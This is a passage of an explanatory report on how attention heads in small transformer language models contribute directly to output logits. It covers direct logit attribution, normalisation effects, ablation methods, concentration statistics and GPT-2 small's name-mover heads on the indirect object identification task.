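# How attention heads share the direct contribution to output logits in small language models, and what this says about capacity

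## How an attention head writes to the output logits

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The model computes the logits from a running sum of vectors. Many parts of the network add to this sum, including attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Part of what each head adds raises or lowers a given token's logit without further processing, and researchers compute this part using direct logit attribution (DLA).

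The direct contribution to an answer sometimes comes mostly from a handful of heads and is sometimes shared by dozens. Either pattern in a small model might be due to its size, since it has few heads to divide among its tasks, but judging that explanation first requires knowing what direct contribution measures.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each token and adds another vector that marks the token's position. In every layer, the heads take these vectors as input and add their outputs to them. An MLP layer (a feed-forward block that works on one position at a time) then does the same. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum of everything added to it.

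*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer communicates through it. After the last layer, the model normalises the sum, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits. This matrix holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the normalised sum.

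An attention layer's output is a sum with one term for each head, so each head's contribution to it can be calculated exactly. Textbooks describe the layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix, which makes the heads' outputs look mixed together. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into this sum.

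### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head's computation has two parts. One decides which earlier positions the head draws on, the other what it copies from them. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches the head. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$a_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j .$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are a softmax over positions $j$ of the products $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$ divided by the square root of the head width, so they are positive and sum to one. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, therefore determine where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head the QK circuit. The other half, the OV circuit, is the product of the output and value matrices, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and determines what the head writes for given attention weights.

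In GPT-2 small, $W_{OV}$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the head first projects its input to a value vector of 64 numbers, the head width. Each head can therefore write only to a fixed subspace of at most 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional residual stream.

The split between QK and OV limits a head in another way. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models with a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK half links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the OV half uses "keep" to raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". Because the OV half has no access to the attending word, the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A model could separate the phrases by using two heads instead of one.

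### Deriving the direct contribution

At the position where the model makes its prediction, the final residual stream $r$ is the sum of the embedding $e$, the outputs $a_h$ of all heads and the outputs $m_l$ of all MLP layers:

$$r = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l .$$

If the model applied the unembedding directly to $r$, the logit of token $w$ would be $u_w \cdot r$, where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding vector. Because the inner product is linear, this logit would be a sum of one term per component, and the head's term would be $u_w \cdot a_h$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines DLA as this term. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes DLA as an extension of the "logit lens", an older technique that applies the unembedding to the whole stream partway through the network. DLA applies it to one component's output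 at a time.

Real models normalise $r$ first. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, and the gain and bias are fixed after training, so all three can merge into the unembedding. Only the division resists, because $\sigma$ depends on the entire stream and hence on every component at once. (Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the averaging and divides by the root mean square. The difficulty is the same.)

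The usual remedy is to run the model once without interference, note the value of $\sigma$ in this clean run, and treat it as a constant. With $\bar a_h$ for the head's output after subtraction of its average, the direct contribution of head $h$ to token $w$ is then

$$c_h(w) = \frac{(\gamma \odot u_w) \cdot \bar a_h}{\sigma},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For a correct token $w$ against a chosen wrong token $w'$, the contribution to the logit difference is

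$$c_h(w, w') = \frac{\big(\gamma \odot (u_w - u_{w'})\big) \cdot \bar a_h}{\sigma}.$$

The learned bias adds a constant that belongs to no head.

The formula for a logit difference is often more useful than the single-token formula, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits. A head that raises every logit by one changes no probability, yet its contribution under the single-token formula is one. Taking the difference between two logits cancels this shared increase. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with the same problem by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. A difference measures only how much a head favors the correct token over one particular wrong token, so the result depends on which wrong token is chosen. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head that promotes both names equally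 does a lot to help the model favor "Mary" over "the" or "a", but contributes zero to the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

All the contributions together must reproduce the model's output, so the breakdown can be checked. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) ran this check on every prompt in its study and found a mean error of 0.045 nats (the natural unit for logits) in a Qwen model and 0.048 nats in SmolLM3.

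In a three-dimensional example, the output direction (correct token minus wrong token) is (1, −1, 0), the normalisation scale is 2 and the gain is 1. The entries of the output direction sum to zero, so subtracting the average makes no difference.

| Head | Vector written | Length of vector | Inner product with (1, −1, 0) | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 2.24 | 2 | 1.0 |
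| B | (0.5, 0.5, 3) | 3.08 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | −1 | −0.5 |

Head B writes the longest vector but has no direct effect, because it raises both tokens' logits by the same amount and most of its output lies in a dimension that the comparison ignores. Head C writes a short vector, but all of it lowers the correct token's logit relative to the other token's. The size of a head's output is therefore a poor measure of its direct contribution. Although head B has a zero in the last column, it may still affect the logits indirectly if a later layer uses the 3 that it wrote to the third dimension.

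### What the frozen scale leaves out

Holding $\sigma$ fixed buys additivity at a cost. If an experimenter really removes a head, the stream changes length, the scale changes with it, and every other component's contribution grows or shrinks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work this out for a head with no later layers to influence. With $S$ for the scale before removal and $S'$ for the scale after it, the change in the correct token's logit is

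$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta c_h ,$$

where $\Delta c_h$ is the change in the head's direct contribution at the old scale. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. Removing the head costs 0.51 and the rescaling returns 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A two per cent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. The distortion is much milder for a logit difference of three or four points, where the same ratio returns less than a tenth of a point.

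One could instead linearise the normalisation properly, using its matrix of first derivatives. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from that version, then simplifies it for practical use. The derivative gives the right answer for a small change to a head's output, but it cannot divide up the logit, because rescaling the whole stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged and so, under RMSNorm, the contributions computed from the derivative sum to zero. The frozen scale is better for tracing where a logit came from, though the result does not predict what removing a head would do. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates a head's contribution from the effect of removal by using the clean-run scale for both the intact and the altered model and counting the effect of the final normalisation as a separate term.

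### Direct contribution and total effect

A head's total effect is the change in the output when an experimenter alters the head and lets all later layers respond. Its direct effect, in the definition McGrath and colleagues take from causal inference, is the change when everything else keeps its value from the clean run. They show that with the normalisation scale held constant, setting a head's output to zero has a direct effect equal to minus its DLA score. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) expresses the distinction by splitting the logits into $W_U a$, the head's own contribution, and $W_U R(a)$, where $R$ is all the computation after the head, which may depend on what the head wrote.

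In a one-layer model without MLP layers, no later layer uses the head outputs. The final residual stream is the embedding plus those outputs (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, 2025), so, normalisation aside, a head's direct effect on the logits is its total effect. With more layers, a head can have a large direct effect and no total effect, or the reverse.

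A head can have a large total effect on the logits but almost no direct effect. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the two-layer models they studied, these heads depend on a first-layer head that attends to the preceding token and records it at the next position. That first-layer head need not promote the answer itself, but without it the induction heads cannot find the right position to attend to. DLA attributes the answer to the last component that wrote it and leaves out the earlier components that determined what it wrote.

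In the opposite case, a later component cancels what a head wrote. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f(x)$. If $f(x) = -x$, the direct effect of $x$ is $x$, but its total effect is zero. Something similar happens in GELU-4L, a real four-layer model. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) tracked the output of one first-layer head through the residual stream and found it fully present until the third layer's attention heads removed nearly all of it. The head's DLA score therefore measures the contribution of a vector that is mostly gone by the time the model computes its logits. The scores of this head and the heads that erase its output sum to the correct total, but each score is misleading on its own.

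Direct contribution is also skewed towards late layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared components' direct contributions with the effect of removing them, and found that the later half of the network contributed about twice as much directly as the earlier half. Removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32 per cent of predictions, against 29 per cent for the earlier half. A ranking by direct contribution will therefore tend to put late heads at the top, even where early heads affect predictions about as much.

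Experiments are needed to tell how well a component's direct contribution matches the effect of ablating it in a given model. McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct contribution suggests, since it should also disrupt downstream computation. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that it did less damage for most prompts and layers, largely because later layers partly compensated, an effect called self-repair.

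Papers use "direct effect" for different quantities. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) measured the direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small by path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on another input, freezes all the other heads, and lets the MLP layers and normalisation recompute. *HydraHead* (2026) likewise freezes only later attention. If a head's output causes an MLP layer to promote the answer, path patching includes that gain but DLA does not. The two methods often identify the same heads, but their numbers are not interchangeable.

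### Three ways to remove a head

Measuring a total effect means putting something in the place of the head's output, and the replacement influences the answer.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple, but the zero vector can be very unlike the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. Zero ablation also disturbs the normalisation more than other ablation methods do. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, one of a family of open research models, and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. On every one of these tokens, zero ablation changed the normalisation scale in the direction that amplifies the remaining logits. For another head, in the last attention layer of the same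 model, zero ablation could even raise the correct logit where the head had been contributing positively to it.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of texts. This removes what varies within the set and keeps what is constant, so what the experiment tests depends on the choice of texts. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". They averaged over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the information needed for the task.

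Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input. The replacement is at least a vector that the model produces in normal operation. Any single replacement also has effects specific to the input it came from, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts to average them out.

Only zero ablation matches DLA directly. If head A in the example above wrote (1, 0, 1) on average, mean ablation would lower its direct contribution from 1.0 to 0.5. Even before any later layer reacted, an experimenter would see only half the drop expected from the DLA score.

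### Small models, capacity and redundancy

In this report, "small" models range from one-layer toy models to models with about a billion parameters, such as Pythia-1B. GPT-2 small is the standard case, mostly because so much work on individual heads has used it and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that it gives the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The heads, the MLP layers and the embedding together account for this difference.

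Capacity is how much computation a model can hold. It has several limits, and a model can reach one without reaching the others. The number of heads limits how many attention patterns a layer can form at once. Head width limits how much information each head can move with its pattern, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads sometimes use the same pattern to move more. The heads and MLP layers share the residual width. In GPT-2 small, the heads' 9,216 output dimensions and the MLP layers' 36,864 neurons all write into the same 768 dimensions. MLP width limits how much of the heads' computation the MLP layers can take over. A claim that a small model "lacks capacity" is vague unless it specifies which limit.

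Redundancy means that more than one component can do the same job, whether or not all of them are doing it. DLA measures only what each head contributes on the text at hand, so a head that could do the job but isn't doing it scores about the same as a head that could never do it. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that a head may put no attention weight on a token simply because another head already attends to it and does the same job.

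The way direct contribution is spread across heads does not by itself show whether a model is short of capacity. Suppose three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small supply most of the direct contribution on some task. The model may have too few heads to keep duplicates, it may have spare capacity but have been trained in a way that never favored duplicates, or it may have other heads that could do the task but are inactive. An even spread is just as ambiguous, since many heads may share a task because none has the capacity to do it alone, or because nothing in training favored concentrating it in one place.

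## Measuring whether a few heads dominate

Direct logit attribution gives each head one signed number per prompt. Judging whether a few heads dominate means reducing all these numbers to one, and the usual ways of doing this can give conflicting answers for the same model.

Suppose a model has six heads, whose contributions to a logit difference are +3.0, +1.0, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The contributions sum to 3.0, and their absolute values sum to 7.0. The top head's contribution is therefore 100 per cent of the net sum but only 43 per cent of the absolute sum, which counts contributions both for and against the correct token.

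### Concentration statistics

Let $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_H$ be the absolute contributions of $H$ heads, from largest to smallest, and let $T$ be their sum. The top-$k$ share is

$$S_k = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_k}{T}.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the rank-1 share. Smithline and Mascioli (2026) computed it in *Sparsity Moves Computation* for small models they trained on addition. In the six-head example, the rank-1 share is 0.43 and the top-2 share is 0.64.

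The rank-1 share takes no account of how the other heads divide the remainder. The effective number of heads does:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_h a_h\right)^2}{\sum_h a_h^2}.$$

If $r$ heads contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $r$. In the example, it is 49/13, or about 3.8 heads out of six. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) uses the same formula, called the participation ratio, to estimate how many heads attend to a relevant token in a long text. That calculation needs no absolute values because attention weights are never negative. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure, the Hoyer index, to image-recognition networks. The index rescales the square root of $N_{\text{eff}}$ so that 0 means all units contribute equally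 and 1 means a single unit makes the entire contribution.

Entropy gives another effective number. With $p_h = a_h/T$, the entropy is $-\sum_h p_h \ln p_h$, and its exponential equals $r$ when $r$ heads share the total equally. For the example, the exponential is 4.6. *Contribution Weights* (2026) uses entropy to describe how a single head divides its output among the tokens it attends to, and its results show that one outlier can change entropy a lot. In LLaMA-8B, the average entropy of the attention weights was 1.21 with the first token of the text included and 2.61 without it, because many heads put much of their attention on that token.

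The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, averages the gaps between all pairs of heads:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |a_i - a_j|}{2HT}.$$

It is 0 for an even split and approaches 1 when one head among many supplies the whole contribution. Finally, the number of heads needed for 80 per cent is the smallest $k$ with $S_k \ge 0.8$. This threshold is arbitrary. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used a threshold of 90 per cent to count how many of Pythia-160M's heads contribute to each unit of a replacement attention layer, and found that about half of the units drew mainly on one head.

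| Statistic | Six-head example | Even split, 4 heads | Even split, 6 heads | Even split, 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 share | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.007 |
| Top-2 share | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.014 |
| Effective number, from squares | 3.8 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads needed for 80% | 4 | 4 | 5 | 116 |

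A rank-1 share is hard to interpret without the number of heads. A share of 0.3 is close to the even split of 0.25 in a four-head model, but in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, it is more than forty times the even split. The even split is the lowest possible rank-1 share, and real models will exceed it by chance. If head contributions were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the rank-1 share would average a little under 0.5 with 4 heads and about 0.025 with 144. The effective number of heads in the larger model would be about 92, even though no head has a special role.

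The statistics also differ in how they treat a long tail of small contributions, so the same model can look concentrated by one statistic and spread out by another. Suppose two heads in one model each supply half of the total, while in a second model one head supplies half and fifty others supply 1 per cent each. Both models have a rank-1 share of 0.5. The first has an effective number of 2 by either formula, and reaching 80 per cent takes two heads. The second has an effective number of 3.9 by the formula with squares and 14 by the entropy formula, and reaching 80 per cent takes 31 heads.

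Idle heads matter when comparing models of different sizes. If the six-head model gained 138 heads that contribute nothing, its rank-1 share and effective number would stay the same, but its Gini coefficient would rise from 0.38 to 0.97, and its effective number divided by $H$ would fall from 0.63 to 0.03. By the last two measures, the larger model would look far more concentrated, even though the same heads make the same contributions.

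### Positive and negative contributions

Shares of the net sum are unreliable when some contributions are negative. In the six-head example, the four positive heads add up to 5.0, or 167 per cent of the net. If the negative heads grew until the net fell to 0.1, the top head's share would be 3,000 per cent, although its own output had not changed. With the original values, it takes one head to reach 80 per cent of the net, but four to reach 80 per cent of the absolute sum.

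Absolute values keep every share between 0 and 1, but they count negative contributions the same as positive ones. If the −1.5 in the example were −4.0, the rank-1 share would be 0.42, almost the same as before, but the "dominant" head would be the one with the most negative contribution to the correct token. Reporting positive and negative heads separately is safer. In the original example, the top positive head supplies 60 per cent of the positive total, and the top negative head supplies 75 per cent of the negative total.

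Negative contributions can be large in trained models. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a token that appears in the context and that earlier layers already favor. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that in Pythia-410M these heads lower the correct name's logit by about 1.1 on the IOI task, equal to a quarter of the model's final logit difference.

The sign of a head's contribution depends on which logit is subtracted from which, so a negative value need not mean that the head suppresses anything. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured each head's contribution to the counterfactual answer's logit minus the factual answer's logit. Several heads had strongly positive values and two had strongly negative ones, and the study describes those two as supporting the factual answer. Reversing the subtraction would flip every sign but leave the rank-1 share unchanged,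 because that share uses absolute values.

### Averaging over prompts and training runs

Averaging each head's contribution over prompts can hide the fact that one head dominates on each prompt. Suppose one head writes 2 logits on half of the prompts and a second head writes 2 logits on the other half. Each contributes 1 logit on average, so the rank-1 share of the averages is 0.5 and the effective number of heads is 2. But on every individual prompt, a single head makes the entire contribution, and the rank-1 share is 1.0.

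Averaging over prompts can also make an even split look concentrated. Suppose one head contributes +1 on every prompt, while nine others each contribute +1 or −1 at random. On each prompt, all ten heads contribute the same absolute amount, so the rank-1 share is 0.1. Over many prompts, the nine random contributions average to nearly zero, so the rank-1 share of the averages approaches 1.0.

Computing the share on each prompt and then averaging the shares avoids both distortions, but the result doesn't show which head contributed most. A high average means that few heads act at a time, though they may differ between prompts. A high share computed from averaged contributions means that the same few heads act consistently. Researchers need both figures to tell whether particular heads are dedicated to a task.

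Averaging each head's share over training runs can also hide dominance, because the heads within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so head 0 in one run need not correspond to head 0 in a run that starts from another random seed. For example, if a different head supplies 70 per cent in each of four runs of a four-head model, and the others supply 10 per cent each, averaging by head number gives every head 25 per cent, the same result as if all heads had contributed equally.

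Smithline and Mascioli sort the heads within each seed by total absolute contribution before averaging across seeds, so rank 1 is the largest contributor in each run, whichever head that is. They also leave out the bias that all heads in the layer share, since no single head produces it.

The largest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, so picking the top head and measuring its share on the same prompts exaggerates its lead. Choosing the head on one set of prompts and measuring it on another removes the exaggeration. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* does this in its ablation experiments, choosing heads on 1,000 exploratory prompts and then testing them on 2,000 others.

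### Which logits, prompts and components to count

Ranking heads by raw logits can overstate the role of a head that raises all logits equally. If head A adds 2 to every logit and head B adds 1 to the correct token's logit alone, A ranks first, with a 0.67 share of their combined contribution to that logit. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) correct for this by centring, which subtracts the average unembedding vector from the correct token's vector. A's contribution then falls to zero, while B's stays close to 1.

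Centring gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, while softmax depends mostly on the few tokens with high logits. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" has a centred contribution of nearly 2 for "Mary". But if the model already puts almost all its probability on these two names, the probability of "Mary" hardly changes. The logit difference between the names cancels the shared boost, so it is the better measure when a task has one obvious wrong answer. Ordinary text rarely has one, so centred logits are the practical choice there.

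A single token's logit can also exaggerate the importance of a component that raises the correct answer's logit without helping to distinguish it from the alternatives. Smithline and Mascioli found that the feed-forward layer supplied about 60 per cent of the correct token's logit at the tens digit in their addition task. They then swapped one component's output between pairs of inputs that required different operations. Swapping the attention output changed the predicted digit about half of the time, while swapping the feed-forward output changed it about a tenth of the time. The attention layer therefore carried more of the information that separated the competing answers, even though it contributed less to the logit.

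The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of logits. Every IOI prompt requires the same operation, so the same head can have the largest direct effect on all of them. Ordinary text requires many operations, and a head in a Pythia model has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens. Direct effects averaged over ordinary text will therefore tend to look more evenly spread across heads than those averaged over one task, even if each token depends on very few heads.

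A head may also contribute the same amount regardless of the task, which control prompts can reveal. Chen and colleagues traced contributions in GPT-2 small backwards from the heads that write the answer to the components that feed them, using IOI prompts and matched control prompts without the task. In layers 2 to 6, components with an established role in IOI appeared in the trace 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Components in layer 0 ranked highly on both kinds of prompt, so they would have looked important to the task in a study that used only IOI prompts.

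The last choice is whether to count MLP layers as well as heads. If an MLP layer contributed +5.0 alongside the six heads in the example, the absolute total would be 12.0 and the top head's share would drop from 0.43 to 0.25. In Smithline and Mascioli's models of modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock face), feed-forward layers supplied 88 to 99 per cent of the correct logit, so a rank-1 share among heads would only describe how the remainder was divided. But if MLP layers are included, the effective number depends on whether each layer in GPT-2 small counts as one component or as 3,072 neurons.

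### Heads that act through later layers

All these statistics rely on direct logit attribution, which doesn't count a head's effect on later heads. A head that works through later heads can therefore be essential to a task and still have a share close to zero.

On the IOI task, S-Inhibition heads keep later heads from attending to the repeated name. Name Mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four Name Mover heads for this task in Pythia-160M, and a negative one that attends to the same names but lowers their logits. The heads that copy the name contribute directly to the logits, while the S-Inhibition heads that steer them may write nothing that favors either name. Chen and colleagues traced which earlier heads shape the Name Movers' queries, and therefore where they attend, in GPT-2 small. S-Inhibition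 heads typically ranked first.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studied a small model that predicts the next vector in a numerical sequence. It found that heads in the first layer write in the direction of the correct answer and heads in the third layer write against it. Heads in the middle layer write at right angles to the output direction, so their direct contribution is hard to see. The paper's hypothesis is that the first layer overshoots and the third corrects it. A concentration statistic would count both the overshoot and the correction in full and give the middle layer almost no weight.

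One remedy is to replace the plain unembedding with a "tuned lens", a learned map for each layer that approximates how the rest of the network transforms the stream. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses it to reduce the bias against early-layer heads. The result is no longer purely a direct contribution, because the map includes an estimate of later processing.

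### Components that act through the final normalisation

On any one prompt, the frozen normalisation scale divides every contribution by the same number, so it cancels out of all the shares above. The scale still matters when a head's share is used to indicate how the head affects the output.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the final normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's DLA score. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average size of the true direct effect (95 per cent confidence interval, 30 to 66 per cent). It was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The error would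 not alter the heads' shares if it were proportional to each head's effect, but they found no consistent proportion. They used single-token logits, which the frozen scale distorts more than it does logit differences, so the error is probably smaller than 49 per cent for a task such as IOI.

Some components work almost entirely through the normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on any particular token's logit. These neurons write to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Their output increases the stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the differences between logits shrink by the same factor. If that number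 grows by a tenth, logits of 10 and 8 become 9.1 and 7.3, which keeps the ranking the same but makes the model less confident.

To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but the effect stayed about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several other model families, including Pythia and LLaMA2. Baroni and colleagues found independent support in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the three strongest such neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

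Stolfo and colleagues found that when a model continues a repeated sequence, its induction heads use entropy neurons, which are part of an MLP layer, to limit its confidence. The heads' direct contributions don't include this influence, both because it passes through a later layer and because it then acts through the normalisation.

### Counting heads by ablation

Some studies use ablation to count the heads that account for 80 per cent of a behavior. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablates heads in greedy order, the most damaging first, and counts how many it takes to destroy 80 per cent of a model's performance on a task. This "heads-to-80%" is a different quantity from the number of heads that supply 80 per cent of the direct contribution to the logits.

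The two measures would differ even if the rest of the model did not respond to the ablation. In the six-head example, removing the top head alone reduces the logit difference from 3.0 to 0, although four heads make up 80 per cent of the sum of absolute contributions. Removing the two negative heads would improve performance.

When later layers can react, the gap can widen in either direction. If ten heads copy the answer equally and one early head determines where they all attend, the count is eight by direct contribution and one by ablation. If one head copies the answer and another takes over when it fails, the count is one by direct contribution and two by ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* writes the loss at the output as $D - R - B - N$, where $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, $R$ is the amount offset by weaker copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in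 all other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In that study, crudely rounding the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but reduced the output by only 0.54.

Ablation damage also has no upper limit. When Venkatesh ablated a single first-layer head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average logit difference on IOI fell from 1.37 to −1.03, a drop of 175 per cent. A head's share of an absolute sum cannot exceed 100 per cent, and a first-layer head can also affect the logits indirectly through the 27 later layers. For factual recall, Venkatesh measures damage as lost accuracy. A correct answer then counts as undamaged until a wrong one overtakes it, so a model with wide margins needs more ablations to reach 80 per cent than one with narrow margins, even if their contributions have the same distribution.

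## Which heads dominate in small language models

Most measurements of individual heads are reported as heat maps and lists of leading heads, not as effective numbers or Gini coefficients. They still show that a few of GPT-2 small's 144 heads make most of the direct contribution to the output logits on certain tasks, but not on every task.

### Attention-only models with one or two layers

A transformer without MLP layers is the simplest case, because its logits come entirely from the heads and the token embedding. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this kind with one and two layers. Write $t_j$ for a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. Normalisation aside, the logits of a one-layer model at position $i$ are

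$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

The term before the sums is the direct path from the current token to the output. It does not depend on earlier tokens, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The rest is a sum with one term per head.

Most of these heads copy, meaning that they raise the logit of whichever earlier token they attend to, and they tend to attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next. To count the copying heads, Elhage and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, the matrix that gives an attended token's effect on every logit. The matrix's diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, and the eigenvalues add up to the sum of that diagonal, so a copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer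 model were copying. The test isn't conclusive, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits, but reading through the weights by hand gave the same impression.

Ten heads in this model therefore do the copying, but their number does not determine how the direct contribution divides among them on any given token. They could share every prediction, or each could dominate on its own kind of token. Some of them partly specialise in words such as "Ralph", which the tokeniser splits into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it.

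With two layers, a second-layer head can use what a first-layer head wrote, which makes induction heads possible. For example, the tokeniser splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text has just reached "D" again. At the first occurrence, a first-layer head at "urs" attended to the preceding token and recorded "D" in the residual stream at that position. A second-layer induction head at the new "D" forms a query that matches keys with a record of "D", so it attends to "urs", and its OV half raises the logit of "urs". If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and writes almost nothing.

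Elhage and colleagues checked this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of which words go together is useless. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. Only some of the heads took part, however. In the two-layer model they analysed most closely, most heads had no substantial interaction with heads in the other layer and acted like additional one-layer heads. (They later found a software bug in the diagram behind this comparison and published a corrected version.)

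They also measured how much different parts of the model lowered its loss. They ran the model once and saved all its attention patterns. In a second run, they kept these patterns but withheld every head's output from the residual stream, leaving only the direct path. In a third, they added the head outputs saved during the second run. This restored each head's own term, but not the chains in which one head moves what another has already moved. The chains lowered the loss very little. Among the separate head terms, those of the second layer mattered most. Fixing the attention patterns preserved the first-layer head's help in finding the right position, so the result measures the effect of what heads write and doesn't show which heads the model could do without.

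In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran two-layer attention-only models on two consecutive copies of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* and colored each token by the heads that contributed to predicting it. Head 0 appeared to be the induction head, and several tokens in the second copy had its color. The other heads looked more active in a comparison model trained with a small part of its data repeated many times.

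Hernandez and colleagues judged this difference weak and found the models' predictions more revealing. At the second appearance of "Dursley", the ordinary model gave "ley" a probability of 92 per cent, while the comparison model gave it 10 per cent. The plots suggest that one head can dominate in a two-layer model, but they don't give numerical shares, and they use a passage repeated word for word, which is the text on which an induction head should do best.

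### Three heads that copy the name

GPT-2 small on the IOI task is the best-documented case of a few heads dominating. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first. They filled the templates with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name and object was a single token.

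To find the heads that act on the logits directly, they used path patching at the last position of the prompt. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 raised the correct name's logit relative to the other name's, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. (The labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.)

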